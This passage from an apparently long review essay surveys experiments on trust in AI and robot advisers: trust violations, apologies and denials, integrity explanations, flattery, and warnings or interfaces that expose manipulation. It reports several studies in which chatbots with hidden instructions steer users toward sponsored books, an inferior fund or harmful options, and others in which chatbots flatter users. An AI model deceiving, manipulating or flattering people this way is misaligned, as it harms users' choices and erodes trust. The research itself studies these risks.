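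A second game used real money. In *Trust Violations in Human-Human and Human-Robot Interactions*, Alarcon, Hamdan and colleagues (2022) gave 44 people $50 each and had them play a banker over five rounds. In each round, the banker lent between $1 and $13 to a runner, who collected boxes in a virtual maze and then sent some money back. The runner was either a human or a small humanoid robot, but participants were actually watching recordings in both cases.

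In rounds three and four, the runner showed a failure of ability, integrity or benevolence, depending on the version. In the ability version, it crashed into buildings and wandered into areas with no boxes. In the integrity version, it ran well but returned less than it had promised. In the benevolence version, it went for red boxes, whose earnings it didn't have to share. The banker got the same amount back in every version.

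Lending fell over the rounds, and the type of failure made no detectable difference to how much people lent afterwards. Participants rated the runner's ability lowest when it had run badly. But their ratings of its integrity fell about equally in all three versions, even when it had only crashed into buildings. Kim and colleagues found a similar spillover from ability to integrity with the academic adviser who overlooked an error.

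This result is weak evidence for the outcomes-only view. With about 15 people per type of failure, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of roughly one standard deviation or more, and Alarcon and colleagues call the sample underpowered. The integrity failure may also have been hard to recognize, because bankers never learned how much the runner had earned. They saw it run well and pay back too little, and had to infer that it had kept the difference.

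After the failures, participants risked more money with the robot than with the human, although Alarcon and colleagues had expected people to be less forgiving of a robot that ran badly or broke its word. However, the robot sat on the participant's desk, moving and talking, while the human runner went into another room, so the robot's presence may explain the difference as well as its being a machine does. A later paper on emotional reactions, *Affective Responses to Trust Violations in a Human-Autonomy Teaming Context* (Alarcon, Lyons and colleagues, 2024), found a pattern closer to the one in *How Humans Judge Machines*. Ability failures reduced people's positive feelings more when a robot committed them, and integrity failures did so more when a human did.

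Sebo and colleagues kept the harm constant in a different way, by changing only what a robot said about it. They had 82 people from Yale University and the surrounding town play a shooting game on tablets against a robot called Echo. Before the third round, Echo promised not to use a power-up that freezes the opponent's spaceship for 15 seconds. Echo then used it, exclaiming "Oh no! I hit the wrong button!" to half of the participants and "Yes! You're immobilized!" to the other half.

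In the next round, participants received a power-up of their own. They could freeze Echo, which earned them an average of 58 points, or choose a different weapon, which earned 90. Of those who had heard Echo celebrate, 45 per cent froze it, compared with 21 per cent of those who had heard it blame the wrong button. Many of those who froze Echo said they wanted to get even.

That is good evidence that people respond to a machine's apparent intentions, even to their own disadvantage. The implications for advice are less clear, because Echo was a rival, and retaliating against a rival is different from ignoring a recommendation. The anger also faded, and by the second and third power-ups the two groups no longer differed detectably. We can't tell from these games whether a customer who is furious with a comparison site would be using it again a few days later.

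### Apologies, denials and excuses

The best way to win back people's trust may depend on whether they see a mistake or a betrayal. Sebo and colleagues took their prediction from a 2004 experiment by Peter Kim and colleagues, in which participants played hiring managers and watched an interview with an accountant accused of filing a client's taxes wrongly. Participants trusted her more after an apology than a denial when she was accused of not knowing the tax code, but more after a denial when she was accused of doing it on purpose. An apology admits the fault, and incompetence is easier to forgive than dishonesty.

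After the round in which Echo broke its promise, it either apologised or denied having pressed the button. For the supposed accident, participants who heard an apology rated their trust in Echo at an average of 3.54 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 2.73 for those who heard a denial. For the deliberate breach, trust was slightly higher after a denial, as Peter Kim's experiment would predict, but the difference could have been due to chance.

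Denial was no worse than apology on the questionnaire, but it seemed to provoke twice as much retaliation among participants who had heard Echo celebrate. Of these, 60 per cent froze Echo after a denial and 30 per cent after an apology, although with 20 people in each group the difference just missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). Sebo and colleagues suggest that the retaliation was a gut reaction, while the questionnaire, which came after all ten rounds, gave people time to reflect.

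People who heard Echo apologize and admit that it had broken its promise on purpose agreed more strongly that it had lied to them (6.50 out of 7) than people who heard it deny everything (5.05). This is odd, because the denial was also a blatant lie, as Echo had cheered about freezing them moments earlier. Perhaps some participants took the denial for a malfunction. The accountant's denial was plausible, since the managers hadn't seen what she did, which may be why it worked better than Echo's.

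Echo did best when it called the breach an accident and apologised, which gives companies an incentive to describe deliberate choices as bugs. Sebo and colleagues raise this problem, and point out that in the earlier research people trusted the accused less after a denial was exposed as false than they would have after an apology.

Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, argue that selfish robots are an unrealistic test because robots aren't greedy and have no use for points or money. They studied a more believable conflict of priorities. In their experiment, 44 students, most of them Dutch, followed a partner through two simulated military missions. The partner, a virtual soldier for half the students and a four-legged robot for the other half, was supposed to steer them around explosives. On each mission, an explosion went off a few metres ahead.

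On one mission, the partner then said that its sensor had been too weak to detect the explosive. On the other, it said that it had chosen the quickest route because they were losing time. In both explanations, it acknowledged that the participant had been in danger. Students rated the partner from 1 to 5 before the explosion, after it, and after the explanation.

| Quality rated | Sensor error: before, after explosion, after explanation | Deliberate choice: before, after explosion, after explanation |
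|---|---|---|
| Ability | 4.0, 2.4, 3.0 | 4.2, 2.4, 2.8 |
| Benevolence | 3.8, 3.1, 3.8 | 4.0, 3.2, 2.7 |
| Integrity | 3.9, 3.0, 3.8 | 4.1, 3.1, 3.2 |

After the sensor explanation, benevolence and integrity ratings returned almost to their starting levels. Ability ratings recovered only partly, which seems right, since the sensor was still weak. When the partner said it had taken the risk deliberately, integrity ratings barely changed and benevolence ratings fell below their level after the explosion. Kox and colleagues had expected this explanation to raise ability ratings more, since it implied competence, but it raised them no more than the admission of failure did.

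The partner that chose speed gave its reason openly, so it wasn't being dishonest, and the mission's instructions had asked for speed as well as thoroughness. Students seem to have objected to its putting the schedule ahead of their safety, and they gave it little credit for being candid. So a large part of what these experiments treat as a moral failure may be about whose interests the partner puts first. The wording may also have affected their reaction, because the partner with the weak sensor said it had failed, while the one that chose speed admitted no fault.

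Students reacted similarly to the robot and the soldier. This is evidence against the claim that people ignore a machine's intentions, though with 22 people per partner, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

Studies disagree about how best to repair trust. Kox and colleagues note that some find denials work better after integrity failures and apologies work better after failures of ability, while another reports the reverse.

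### Explanations that stress honesty, transparency or fairness

An adviser can also talk about its principles before anything goes wrong. Mehrotra, Centeio Jorge and colleagues (2024), in *Integrity-based Explanations for Fostering Appropriate Trust in AI Agents*, tested this with 160 people recruited through Prolific and a university mailing list. Participants looked at photographs of 15 dishes from around the world and chose one of four calorie estimates for each. An AI assistant then gave its own answer with an explanation, and participants decided whose answer to submit.

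Four groups of 40 people each saw a different kind of explanation. The basic version gave the data source, a calorie total and an answer. The honesty version added that the assistant valued honesty, and described how confident it was and why. The transparency version described how the assistant reached its answer. The fairness version disclosed possible biases, for example that the people who labelled an Indian curry were all from Western countries and none was a chef. The assistant gave the same answers in every group, and 11 of the 15 were correct.

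Mehrotra and colleagues were interested in appropriate trust, which they define more strictly than appropriate reliance. Someone has it in a given round only if three things line up:

1. They believe that one party, either the AI or themselves, is the better judge of this dish.
2. That party's answer is at least as close to the truth as the other's.
3. They submit that party's answer.

Participants met this standard in 55.2 per cent of rounds with the fairness explanations and 41.8 per cent with the basic ones. The honesty explanations (43.3 per cent) and transparency explanations (41.0 per cent) made little difference.

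Decisions improved much less than those figures suggest. In some rounds, people picked the better answer, or one equally good, despite having said that the other party was the better judge. The researchers counted these rounds separately. When they are added to the appropriate rounds, the share of good choices is 74.5 per cent with the basic explanations and 77.0 per cent with the fairness ones. So the fairness explanations mostly brought people's stated beliefs into line with choices that were already good.

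Some of that may reflect how a checkbox was scored. Participants ticked the box if they thought the AI was the better judge, and leaving it blank counted as thinking they were the better judge. Someone who skipped the box and sensibly took the AI's answer would fail the test. The definition also depends on luck, because it is based on whether the participant or the AI was closer on that particular dish. A person who follows a usually accurate assistant on one of its bad rounds counts as over-trusting it, although following it may have been the best decision at the time.

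By contrast, the honesty explanations raised trust more when the assistant was wrong than when it was right. Participants could adjust a trust meter from 0 to 100 after every round. In Mehrotra and colleagues' statistical model, the explanations added about 8 points in rounds when the assistant was wrong, but only about 3 when it was right. One participant noticed that the assistant "mostly talks about being honest", decided that it was, and trusted it for that reason.

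No version of the assistant behaved dishonestly, so this experiment shows only the effect of professing integrity, which a dishonest assistant could do in the same words. The honesty version did give useful information about the assistant's confidence. This should have helped people reject its wrong answers, but they were no better at doing so than the group given basic explanations. All three integrity versions were also more than twice as long as the basic one, which could account for some of the differences from it. Length can't explain why the fairness version did better than the honesty and transparency versions, which were about as long. The fairness explanations may have worked because they named specific reasons for doubt, such as missing chefs, that people could weigh against their own knowledge of the dish.

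People sometimes care more about which principles an adviser appeals to than about whether they agree with its recommendation. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, 121 Prolific participants completed a questionnaire about their values and then saw three AI advisers respond to everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion or keep more time for family. One adviser recommended the option that the participant's values favoured but gave reasons the participant cared less about. Another appealed to the participant's values but recommended the opposite option. The third matched the participant on both. When asked which adviser they would consult, participants most often chose the one that appealed to their values but recommended the opposite option (40 per cent of choices).

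This fits Mayer and colleagues' definition of integrity, which requires principles the truster finds acceptable, and also a simpler explanation, that people like to hear the other side from someone who cares about the same things. But the preference weakened when participants considered the same advisers for new tasks, and the share who wanted no adviser rose from 12 per cent for a consultation to 38 per cent for letting the AI act on their behalf.

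### Inconsistency that users can and can't see

An adviser may contradict itself because it is careless or because it says whatever suits it. The reason affects reliance less than whether the user can see the contradiction.

Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, studied contradictions within a single answer. In a preregistered experiment, 308 people answered factual questions with help from a language model. The researchers varied whether the model's answers came with an explanation, with sources, and with inconsistencies in the explanation. Explanations made people rely more on the model whether it was right or wrong, but people relied less on a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself.

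A contradiction is useful because readers can spot it without knowing the subject. If an assistant writes that a phone plan has unlimited data and, two lines later, that it stops at 20 gigabytes, even a customer who knows nothing about phone plans can tell that at least one statement is false. But a lack of contradictions doesn't show that an assistant is honest, since one that always favours the same sponsor may never contradict itself.

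In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Krügel and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT several times whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five, and got arguments both for and against. Each participant read just one of these answers and then judged a dilemma of this kind. Participants' judgements moved towards the advice they had read, even when they knew it came from a chatbot. Most said they would have judged the same way without the advice. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* also notes that inconsistent AI advice can influence moral judgements.

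This experiment provides no evidence that people tolerate inconsistency, because no participant saw any. Each participant saw one coherent argument, which contradicted only the argument shown to other participants.

A user could discover the variation by asking again in a fresh conversation. If a system gives one answer with probability q and the opposite answer otherwise, the chance that two attempts disagree is 2q(1 − q). For an evenly split system, that is 50 per cent, and a third attempt raises the chance of seeing both answers to 75 per cent. If the system gives the same answer nine times out of ten, two attempts will disagree only 18 per cent of the time. Someone who has just read a confident argument has little reason to ask again, so a researcher or journalist who compares many users' answers is more likely to discover the inconsistency.

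## Advice that serves a hidden interest or flatters the user

An adviser with a secret sponsor can be well informed, consistent and polite, so the person it advises may see nothing wrong. Scenario experiments avoid this problem by telling readers about the sponsor. Several recent experiments instead let people talk to a working chatbot with a hidden goal, then measured what they chose or believed.

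### Steering readers towards sponsored books

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 American e-book readers recruited on Prolific to choose a book they would receive after the study. The catalogue contained 5,495 real Kindle titles with an average price of $7.40. In each set of search results, the software randomly marked one book in five as sponsored. Participants used either an ordinary search page or a chatbot running on one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. About 400 people used each of the study's five versions.

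| Version | How it treated sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, placement | Listed them first, without a label | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, placement | Showed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat, persuasion | Tried to talk people into them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chat, persuasion with disclosure | Did the same, with a warning beforehand and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
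| Chat, concealed persuasion | Tried to persuade without people noticing | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20 per cent of the time. Listing the sponsored books first raised that figure only slightly, but telling the chatbot to promote them added another 34 percentage points. The five models did not differ detectably.

The chatbots praised the sponsored books and played down the others by adding caveats or describing them briefly and flatly. Conversations with more of this were more likely to end in a sponsored choice, but that is only a correlation because the models chose their own tactics. The chatbots rarely made up facts, so a customer who checked every claim would have found few false ones, but still wouldn't have known how a fair adviser would have described the other books.

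Salvi and colleagues asked participants whether they had noticed any bias or steering and, if so, which books the system favoured. They scored detection accuracy as the share of named books that were sponsored, with zero for anyone who noticed nothing. In the persuasion version, only 22.3 per cent of participants noticed any bias, but about 80 per cent of the books they named were sponsored.

Sponsored choices were 5.7 points lower with the warning and labels, but the difference could be due to chance. The published standard errors are consistent with anything from a reduction of about 12 points to a slight increase. The labelled version also ran in February, two weeks after the unlabelled one finished, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Disclosure may have helped a little, but it left most of the chatbot's influence in place.

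Surprisingly, detection accuracy reached only 35.1 per cent when labels marked the sponsored books. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw the labels but didn't connect them with how the chatbot argued. Some may also have thought that openly labelled promotion doesn't count as bias.

Concealment made the chatbot less persuasive but made its promotion of sponsored books harder to detect. A company that feared exposure might still choose concealment, since the concealed version sold sponsored books far more often than placement did.

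After choosing, participants could keep their book or take $1. Between 30 and 39 per cent kept it, with no reliable difference between versions. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and let people decide again. The share keeping their book fell by about 5 points in each persuasion version, including the one with labels, compared with 3.2 points for chat placement and 1.2 for search.

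Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbots had created real conviction. But the software chose the sponsored books at random, so on average they were as good as the rest, and a reader who ended up with one had lost little. Most participants also preferred a dollar to a book that cost several times as much, so they can't have cared greatly which one they got. (The researchers eventually paid out the book's price in cash because they couldn't deliver the books, but nobody knew that during the experiment.)

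### A fund that is always worse

Unlike the choice between books, the choice in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) has a right answer. In each of six periods, investors received 100 units of experimental money and decided how much to put into an index fund. They then chose between two providers whose funds tracked the same index. Provider A charged 2 units per contribution plus 9 per cent of the final value, while Provider B charged 6 units plus 3 per cent.

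| Contribution per period | Left after A's fees | Left after B's fees |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | (50 − 2) × 0.91 = 43.68 | (50 − 6) × 0.97 = 42.68 |
| 100 | (100 − 2) × 0.91 = 89.18 | (100 − 6) × 0.97 = 91.18 |

These figures leave out the index's gains and losses, which multiply both providers' results by the same factor. Whether the market rises or falls, someone who contributes 50 units therefore does better with A, and someone who contributes 100 does better with B. B becomes the better choice above about 67 units. Investors fixed their contribution before they saw the exact fees, so each faced one better and one worse provider, whatever their attitude to risk.

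The final sample had 3,700 people from Prolific, of whom 2,300 were investors and the rest played human advisers or the bank. Some investors got no advice. Others talked to a chatbot based on GPT-5 mini, which the researchers had told to promote one of the two providers, chosen at random, or to a human adviser who would earn £2.50 if the investor chose a particular provider. In one version, the chatbot belonged to the investor's bank, and investors knew that a participant representing the bank would receive a bonus that depended on the investor's choice.

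| Adviser | Chose the better provider when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better provider when the adviser promoted the worse one |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Bank's chatbot | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Human without financial training | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Professional financial adviser | 82.2% | 38.4% |

Without advice, 63.7 per cent chose the better provider. The neutral chatbot raised that share by 23.6 percentage points when it promoted the better provider and lowered it by 29.3 points when it promoted the worse one. It also misled people who would have chosen well without it. Among investors who contributed at least 67 units, 87.7 per cent chose the better provider without advice, but only about 48 per cent did so after a chatbot promoted the worse one.

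Both chatbots influenced people more than the untrained human advisers did. Professional advisers came closer, and when they promoted the worse provider, their results did not differ significantly from the chatbots'. Greubel and colleagues treat the comparison as exploratory because that group had only 200 investors. Chatbots and humans used similar arguments, mostly about fees. The researchers also had GPT-5 mini rate the transcripts without information about who had written them. It rated the chatbots' advice as more persuasive, but the chatbots ran on the same model.

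Greubel and colleagues had expected the bank's financial interest to make investors more sceptical, but it had no detectable effect. The margin of error is about 8 points either way when the chatbot promoted the worse provider, so a moderate effect remains possible. Investors were also told only that the bank might gain from their choice, not how much or from which provider. They could guess that it was the one the chatbot recommended, but a bank can also profit from selling a good product, and the chatbot recommended the better provider in about half of the conversations.

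The stakes were also tiny. With average returns, choosing the wrong provider would cost someone who contributed 100 units about 22 units over the whole experiment, or less than 6 pence. An investor who found the fees confusing had little financial reason to work them out, and could reasonably leave the decision to whoever seemed to understand them. The experiment shows that a chatbot can persuade people to choose an objectively inferior product, but people might check the sums more carefully if their pensions were at stake.

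### Manipulation that users miss, and an interface that exposes it

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave 233 people hypothetical decisions about shopping or personal problems. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. For example, one harmful option for a shopper looking for a fitness tracker had a low initial price but a subscription that would eventually take the cost over budget. Participants rated the options, talked to an assistant based on GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated them again. The assistant was either neutral or had secret instructions to steer them towards one of the harmful options.

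In the shopping decisions, people switched to a harmful option about 62 per cent of the time with the manipulative assistant. With the neutral one, the rate was 35.8 per cent according to the paper's abstract and 28.3 per cent according to its results, a gap of at least 25 points. For the personal problems, such as a conflict with a close friend, the rates were 42.3 per cent with the manipulative assistant and 12.8 per cent with the neutral one.

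Most people still found the manipulative assistant helpful. In the shopping group, 86.8 per cent did, compared with 97.5 per cent for the neutral assistant. Only 13.2 per cent mentioned signs of a hidden motive. More may have been suspicious without saying so, because nobody asked them directly.

Another version of the assistant also had a list of established manipulation tactics, such as guilt trips and false urgency. It was no more effective, though the comparison is rough because each group had about 40 people. In this version, 28.9 per cent of shoppers mentioned signs of a hidden motive, but suspicion doesn't seem to have protected people much. Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden goal is enough and that a company wouldn't need expertise in manipulation. However, participants had nothing to lose and were acting out a written scenario about an imaginary user.

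Exposing manipulation as it happens can make a considerable difference. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 488 Americans ask a chatbot for advice on a topic they chose. The chatbot secretly pushed a harmful view, for instance by nudging someone who asked about managing money towards high-risk decisions. For 238 participants, a notice after the third reply warned that the chatbot could be manipulative, and the interface then tagged each manipulative reply. Clicking a reply highlighted the relevant phrase, explained the tactic, and named the hidden goal it might serve.

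Before and after the conversation, participants rated how true they thought a statement was, from 0 to 100. They moved an average of 15.3 points towards the chatbot's view without the interface and 3.3 points with it, a reduction of 78 per cent.

| Rating, from 1 to 7 | Effect of the interface (d) |
|---|---|
| The AI is ethical | −0.85 |
| The AI had good intentions | −0.84 |
| The AI is reliable | −0.78 |
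| The AI is capable | −0.52 |
| I plan to act on at least some of the advice | −0.52 |

Trust in the AI's intentions fell from 5.02 to 3.51, and the effect on intended reliance was noticeably smaller. The questions may explain part of that difference, because calling the chatbot unethical nearly repeats what the interface displayed, while planning to act on its advice does not. Some people may also have thought the adviser was manipulative but still made a few useful suggestions.

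The phone-plan vignettes left open whether evidence of dishonesty also makes an adviser seem less competent, and the fall in perceived capability suggests that it can. Both groups talked to the same chatbot, yet people with the interface rated it as less capable, even though the interface criticised its motives and tactics rather than its knowledge. McGrath and colleagues' participants may well have drawn a similar inference about the assistant with hidden sponsors.

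This protection isn't ready for use outside the laboratory. The interface identified each tactic from the plan the chatbot recorded before writing a reply, and a real manipulator wouldn't share its plans. When Smith and colleagues tried to detect tactics from the text alone, an AI classifier's labels barely agreed with those of two human readers, who agreed only moderately with each other.

Even when people could see the tags, they confronted the chatbot about its motives in only 4.6 per cent of their messages. They disputed its claims much more often, for instance by saying that the advice didn't suit their circumstances. In about 40 per cent of their messages, they just carried on with the conversation.

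### Flattery

A sycophantic chatbot agrees with its users or praises them whether or not they deserve it. This is an integrity failure because the approval looks like an honest assessment but isn't one. No outside sponsor pays for it, although the company that runs the chatbot benefits if people enjoy the approval and come back. Flattery can be obvious enough to cause a scandal, as it did in 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because of it.

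*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, by Myra Cheng and colleagues (*Science*, 2026), reports three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns. Half of them used a chatbot that treated their actions as justified, and the rest used one that disapproved. People who received approval felt about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale than the others, and were about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends.

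Participants also trusted the flattering chatbot more. They rated it 0.43 points higher for performance trust and 0.45 points higher for moral trust, and they were more inclined to use it again. The less honest adviser therefore scored higher on a questionnaire meant to measure integrity. Participants often described the flattering chatbots as objective, fair or honest.

In another of the experiments, 801 people read a reply to an imagined conflict. Some believed that a human had written it and others that an AI had. Moral trust was about 1.1 points lower among people who thought the reply came from an AI, a much larger drop than most warning labels cause. This lower trust did not detectably reduce the effect of flattery on their judgement.

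These experiments can't show whether people reward flattery or punish criticism, because none of them included a neutral chatbot. Cheng and colleagues found that people tended to read neutral replies as approval.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, added the missing comparison, a chatbot with no special instructions. They had 200 people discuss debatable proposals, such as a four-day working week, with one of four versions of the same model. Average trust was 4.26 out of 5 for the ordinary version and 3.73 for one instructed to put accuracy before agreement. Two versions designed to flatter were no more trusted than the ordinary one.

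The ordinary version already tended to agree with users. In separate tests with two possible answers, it sided with the user's stated view between 72 and 80 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would be neutral. When a simulated user repeatedly argued for wrong answers, the accuracy-first version ended up right on 81.9 per cent of questions, compared with 59.6 per cent for the ordinary version and 8.7 per cent for the most flattering one. The participants never saw these questions, so they didn't knowingly prefer a less accurate adviser. Naveed and Fain point out that their instructions may have changed the chatbot's tone as well as how often it disagreed, and people may have disliked the tone.

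In an even larger study, *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) found that people rated a more flattering chatbot as less useful and less enjoyable than an ordinary one. They gave 1,510 Americans ten decisions each from a set of 30, most of them with money at stake. The decisions ranged from investing in shares to sharing money with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either decided alone or first talked to one of the chatbots. Participants also seemed less keen to use the more flattering chatbot again, although the evidence for that is weaker (p < 0.10).

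The ordinary chatbot favoured the user's side too. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's initial leaning. Yet on average it moved people away from their leanings, and it reduced the gap between people who leaned in opposite directions by 0.22 standard deviations. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82 per cent had predicted that the gap would grow. The extra flattery weakened the moderating effect but didn't leave people further apart than those who had decided alone.

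Conlon and Schwardmann's explanation is that even a biased adviser tells people things they hadn't considered. In tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot made people slightly more accurate. Someone discussing a quarrel with a friend may care less about information than about whether they behaved well, and Cheng and colleagues instructed the chatbot in their experiment to tell people that they had behaved well.

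Together, the three studies suggest that people rate an adviser lower when it disapproves of them or challenges them, but don't rate it higher when it flatters them more than chatbots already do. Naveed and Fain had only about 50 people per version, so they could have missed a small preference for the flattering versions.

People can recognise flattery when someone asks them about it. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated highly sycophantic chatbots as far more sycophantic than restrained ones (d = 2.32). But in *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), where beginners tried to fix faults in machine-learning programs, most users of a sycophantic assistant said they hadn't noticed any flattery. They were presumably concentrating on the program, and nobody had told them to look for flattery. Users of the most sycophantic version relied on it too much and did poorly.

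Users who notice flattery react in different ways. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), an analysis of online discussions about ChatGPT, quotes one user who could no longer trust its evaluations and reports that others welcomed the support. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), a study of repeated conversations, participants ended up nearly as likely to seek personal advice from the flattering AI as from close friends and family.

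### Warning people about flattery

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested whether it helps to warn people that a chatbot may flatter them. They had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict with a flattering chatbot. One group saw no label, and a second saw a banner that only identified the chatbot as AI, which made no detectable difference. A third group saw a warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. A fourth saw the same warning, with an added line that this can harm relationships and well-being.

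The chatbot and procedure were much the same as in Cheng and colleagues' earlier experiment with live conversations, so its results roughly indicate how much influence there was to remove. The middle column below gives those results as d, calculated from the published confidence intervals.

| Outcome | Effect of flattery (approximate d) | Effect of the two explicit warnings (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Moral trust | +0.27 | −0.18, −0.16 |
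| Performance trust | +0.31 | −0.11, −0.11 |
| Intention to use it again | +0.31 | −0.15, −0.11 |
| Belief that one was in the right | +0.64 | −0.08, −0.09 |
| Willingness to make amends | −0.26 | +0.06, −0.01 |

On these figures, the warnings cancelled more than half of the increase in moral trust but only about an eighth of the increase in people's belief that they were right. Neither warning's effect on that belief or on people's willingness to make amends was distinguishable from zero.

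Ibrahim and colleagues decided in advance that an effect of the warnings below 0.15 would be too small to matter. Their data don't quite rule out a larger effect. The confidence intervals for the effect on people's belief that they were right extend to reductions of 0.19 and 0.20, but even a reduction of 0.20 would leave most of the flattery's influence intact. The warnings also didn't make people feel less understood or cared for, which may be why the flattery still influenced them.

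### Knowing about a fault and being exposed to it

Readers of the phone-plan vignette were far less willing to follow the assistant if they learned that it had hidden its sponsors. The live experiments give no evidence that a simple warning would have so large an effect.

| What people learned | Effect on trust | Effect on choices or beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Some books are sponsored, and which ones (Salvi and colleagues) | Not measured | 55.5% chose a sponsored book, against 61.2% without disclosure |
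| The bank may gain from the investor's choice (Greubel and colleagues) | Not measured | 35.2% resisted the worse provider, against 34.4% with the neutral chatbot |
| The chatbot may agree with you when you are wrong (Ibrahim and colleagues) | d from −0.11 to −0.18 | No reliable change |
| Which phrases are manipulative, and what goal they serve (Smith and colleagues) | d = −0.84 for good intentions | Beliefs moved 3.3 points, against 15.3 |

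Readers of the vignette learn only about the assistant's fault. They don't hear the assistant explain why the sponsored plan would suit them, and they can reject it without having to find a plan themselves. Shoppers in Salvi and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, had a friendly conversation with a chatbot about their taste in books, received a recommendation with reasons, and usually had no idea that anyone had paid for it. Even if they saw the label, ignoring the chatbot meant looking for another book.

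The debriefing after that experiment comes closest to a vignette, because people learned afterwards that the chatbot had steered them. On balance, only about 5 in 100 changed their minds about keeping the book. But someone could resent being steered and still want the book, so this result doesn't show whether people would use the chatbot again, which is closer to what the vignette asked.

Low stakes could account for some of the chatbots' influence. Participants risked only a few pence in fees, a book that most of them would have swapped for a dollar, or nothing. They might resist more when a bad choice would do them real harm. This explanation works less well for flattery, since participants were discussing real conflicts they had with people they knew. It also can't explain why vignette readers were so unforgiving, because they had even less to lose.

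People may also have followed the arguments rather than the adviser. A shopper who hears that a thriller is set in her home town may buy it for that reason, whatever she thinks of the chatbot, and an honest adviser might have told her the same thing. Good information probably explains why Conlon and Schwardmann's chatbot improved some decisions despite its bias. It can't fully explain the fund experiment, where no sound argument could show that the worse provider was better. But a chatbot could mislead with true statements, for instance by stressing B's low management fee to someone who contributed too little to benefit from it.

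The labels may also have failed because they didn't indicate that the advice was bad. "Sponsored" means that somebody paid. In Salvi and colleagues' experiment, the sponsored books were chosen at random, so the label carried no information about quality, and a shopper who saw it and bought the book anyway made no mistake. The phone-plan vignette, by contrast, linked the payment to a worse result. The manipulation-exposing interface also showed people that the chatbot was working against them, and it was the only disclosure here that clearly reduced a chatbot's influence.

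That fits the idea that people discount advice once they learn it is harmful, but not when they learn only that the adviser has an interest. But the interface differed from the labels in other ways. It interrupted the conversation, explained particular sentences and kept adding new tags, and its effect was measured on beliefs instead of purchases. A direct test could return to the phone-plan site, with a chatbot that promotes sponsored plans and customers who pay the difference if they choose badly. Some customers would see only the word "Sponsored", while others would also read that sponsored plans cost customers like them an extra $10 a month on average. If only the fuller label changed what people bought, then the plain one had failed because it left out the extra cost.

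## How well trust scores predict following advice

In McGrath and colleagues' scenario studies, people who trusted a system more also said they were more likely to follow its advice. Statistical models that included the trust score explained between 70 and 88 per cent of the variance in stated intention, meaning the differences between people's answers. The link is much weaker in studies that record people's decisions. In the four such studies described below, trust scores explain at most 18 per cent of the variance, and usually 12 per cent or less.

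### Two ratings of the same story

Participants in the scenario studies rated their trust and their intention to follow the advice within minutes of each other, after reading the same paragraph. The questions also overlap, so someone who has just agreed with "I can trust the system" would seem inconsistent if she then disagreed with "I would follow the system's recommendation".

Psychologists call the resulting inflation common-method bias. Suppose a share m of the variance in each rating comes from habits that affect both, such as agreeing readily or wanting to seem consistent. Then

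observed correlation = (1 − m) × true correlation + m

In an invented example where the true correlation is 0.4 and m is 0.3, the observed correlation is 0.58. The share of variance in one score that the other explains is the square of their correlation, so it rises from 16 to 34 per cent even though people's trust is no more closely tied to their plans. Nobody has measured m for the phone-plan story.

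The extreme stories also made people's intentions easier to predict. When two groups of equal size differ by d, the difference between them accounts for d² ÷ (d² + 4) of the total variance. Intention to follow the medical app differed by a d of 2.5, so which story someone had read explains about 61 per cent of the variance without a trust score, and the model for the app included the story. For the self-driving car, where d was 0.8, the story explains only 14 per cent, so this can't be the whole explanation. But the customers of a real comparison site all use the same assistant, so a trust score would have to predict which of them follow its advice without any such difference between stories.

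### Trust scores and recorded decisions

The Trust in Automation Scale is much worse at predicting decisions. Kopka, Majeed and colleagues (2025) used it under another name, alongside a new ten-item questionnaire about health advice, in *The Trust in AI-Generated Health Advice (TAIGHA) Scale and Short Version (TAIGHA-S)*. They gave each of 385 UK adults from Prolific one of 27 descriptions of real patients' symptoms. Participants chose between emergency care, a doctor's appointment and self-care, read advice from an OpenAI model, chose again, and then answered the questionnaires.

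Most participants had agreed with the AI from the start, so they had nothing to change. Kopka and colleagues excluded them and counted the remaining 146 as relying on the AI if they switched to its recommendation. The correlations with switching were 0.37 for the new questionnaire's trust items, 0.26 for the automation scale and 0.09 for general readiness to trust technology. In the journal version, Kopka, Majeed and colleagues (2026) revised these figures to 0.35, 0.24 and 0.07.

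A correlation of 0.24 means that the automation scale explained about 6 per cent of the variance in what people did. If half of all users switch and trust follows a bell curve, about 60 per cent of the more trusting half would switch, compared with about 40 per cent of the less trusting half. A company could use such a score to guess how a large group will behave, but its guesses about individual customers would often be wrong.

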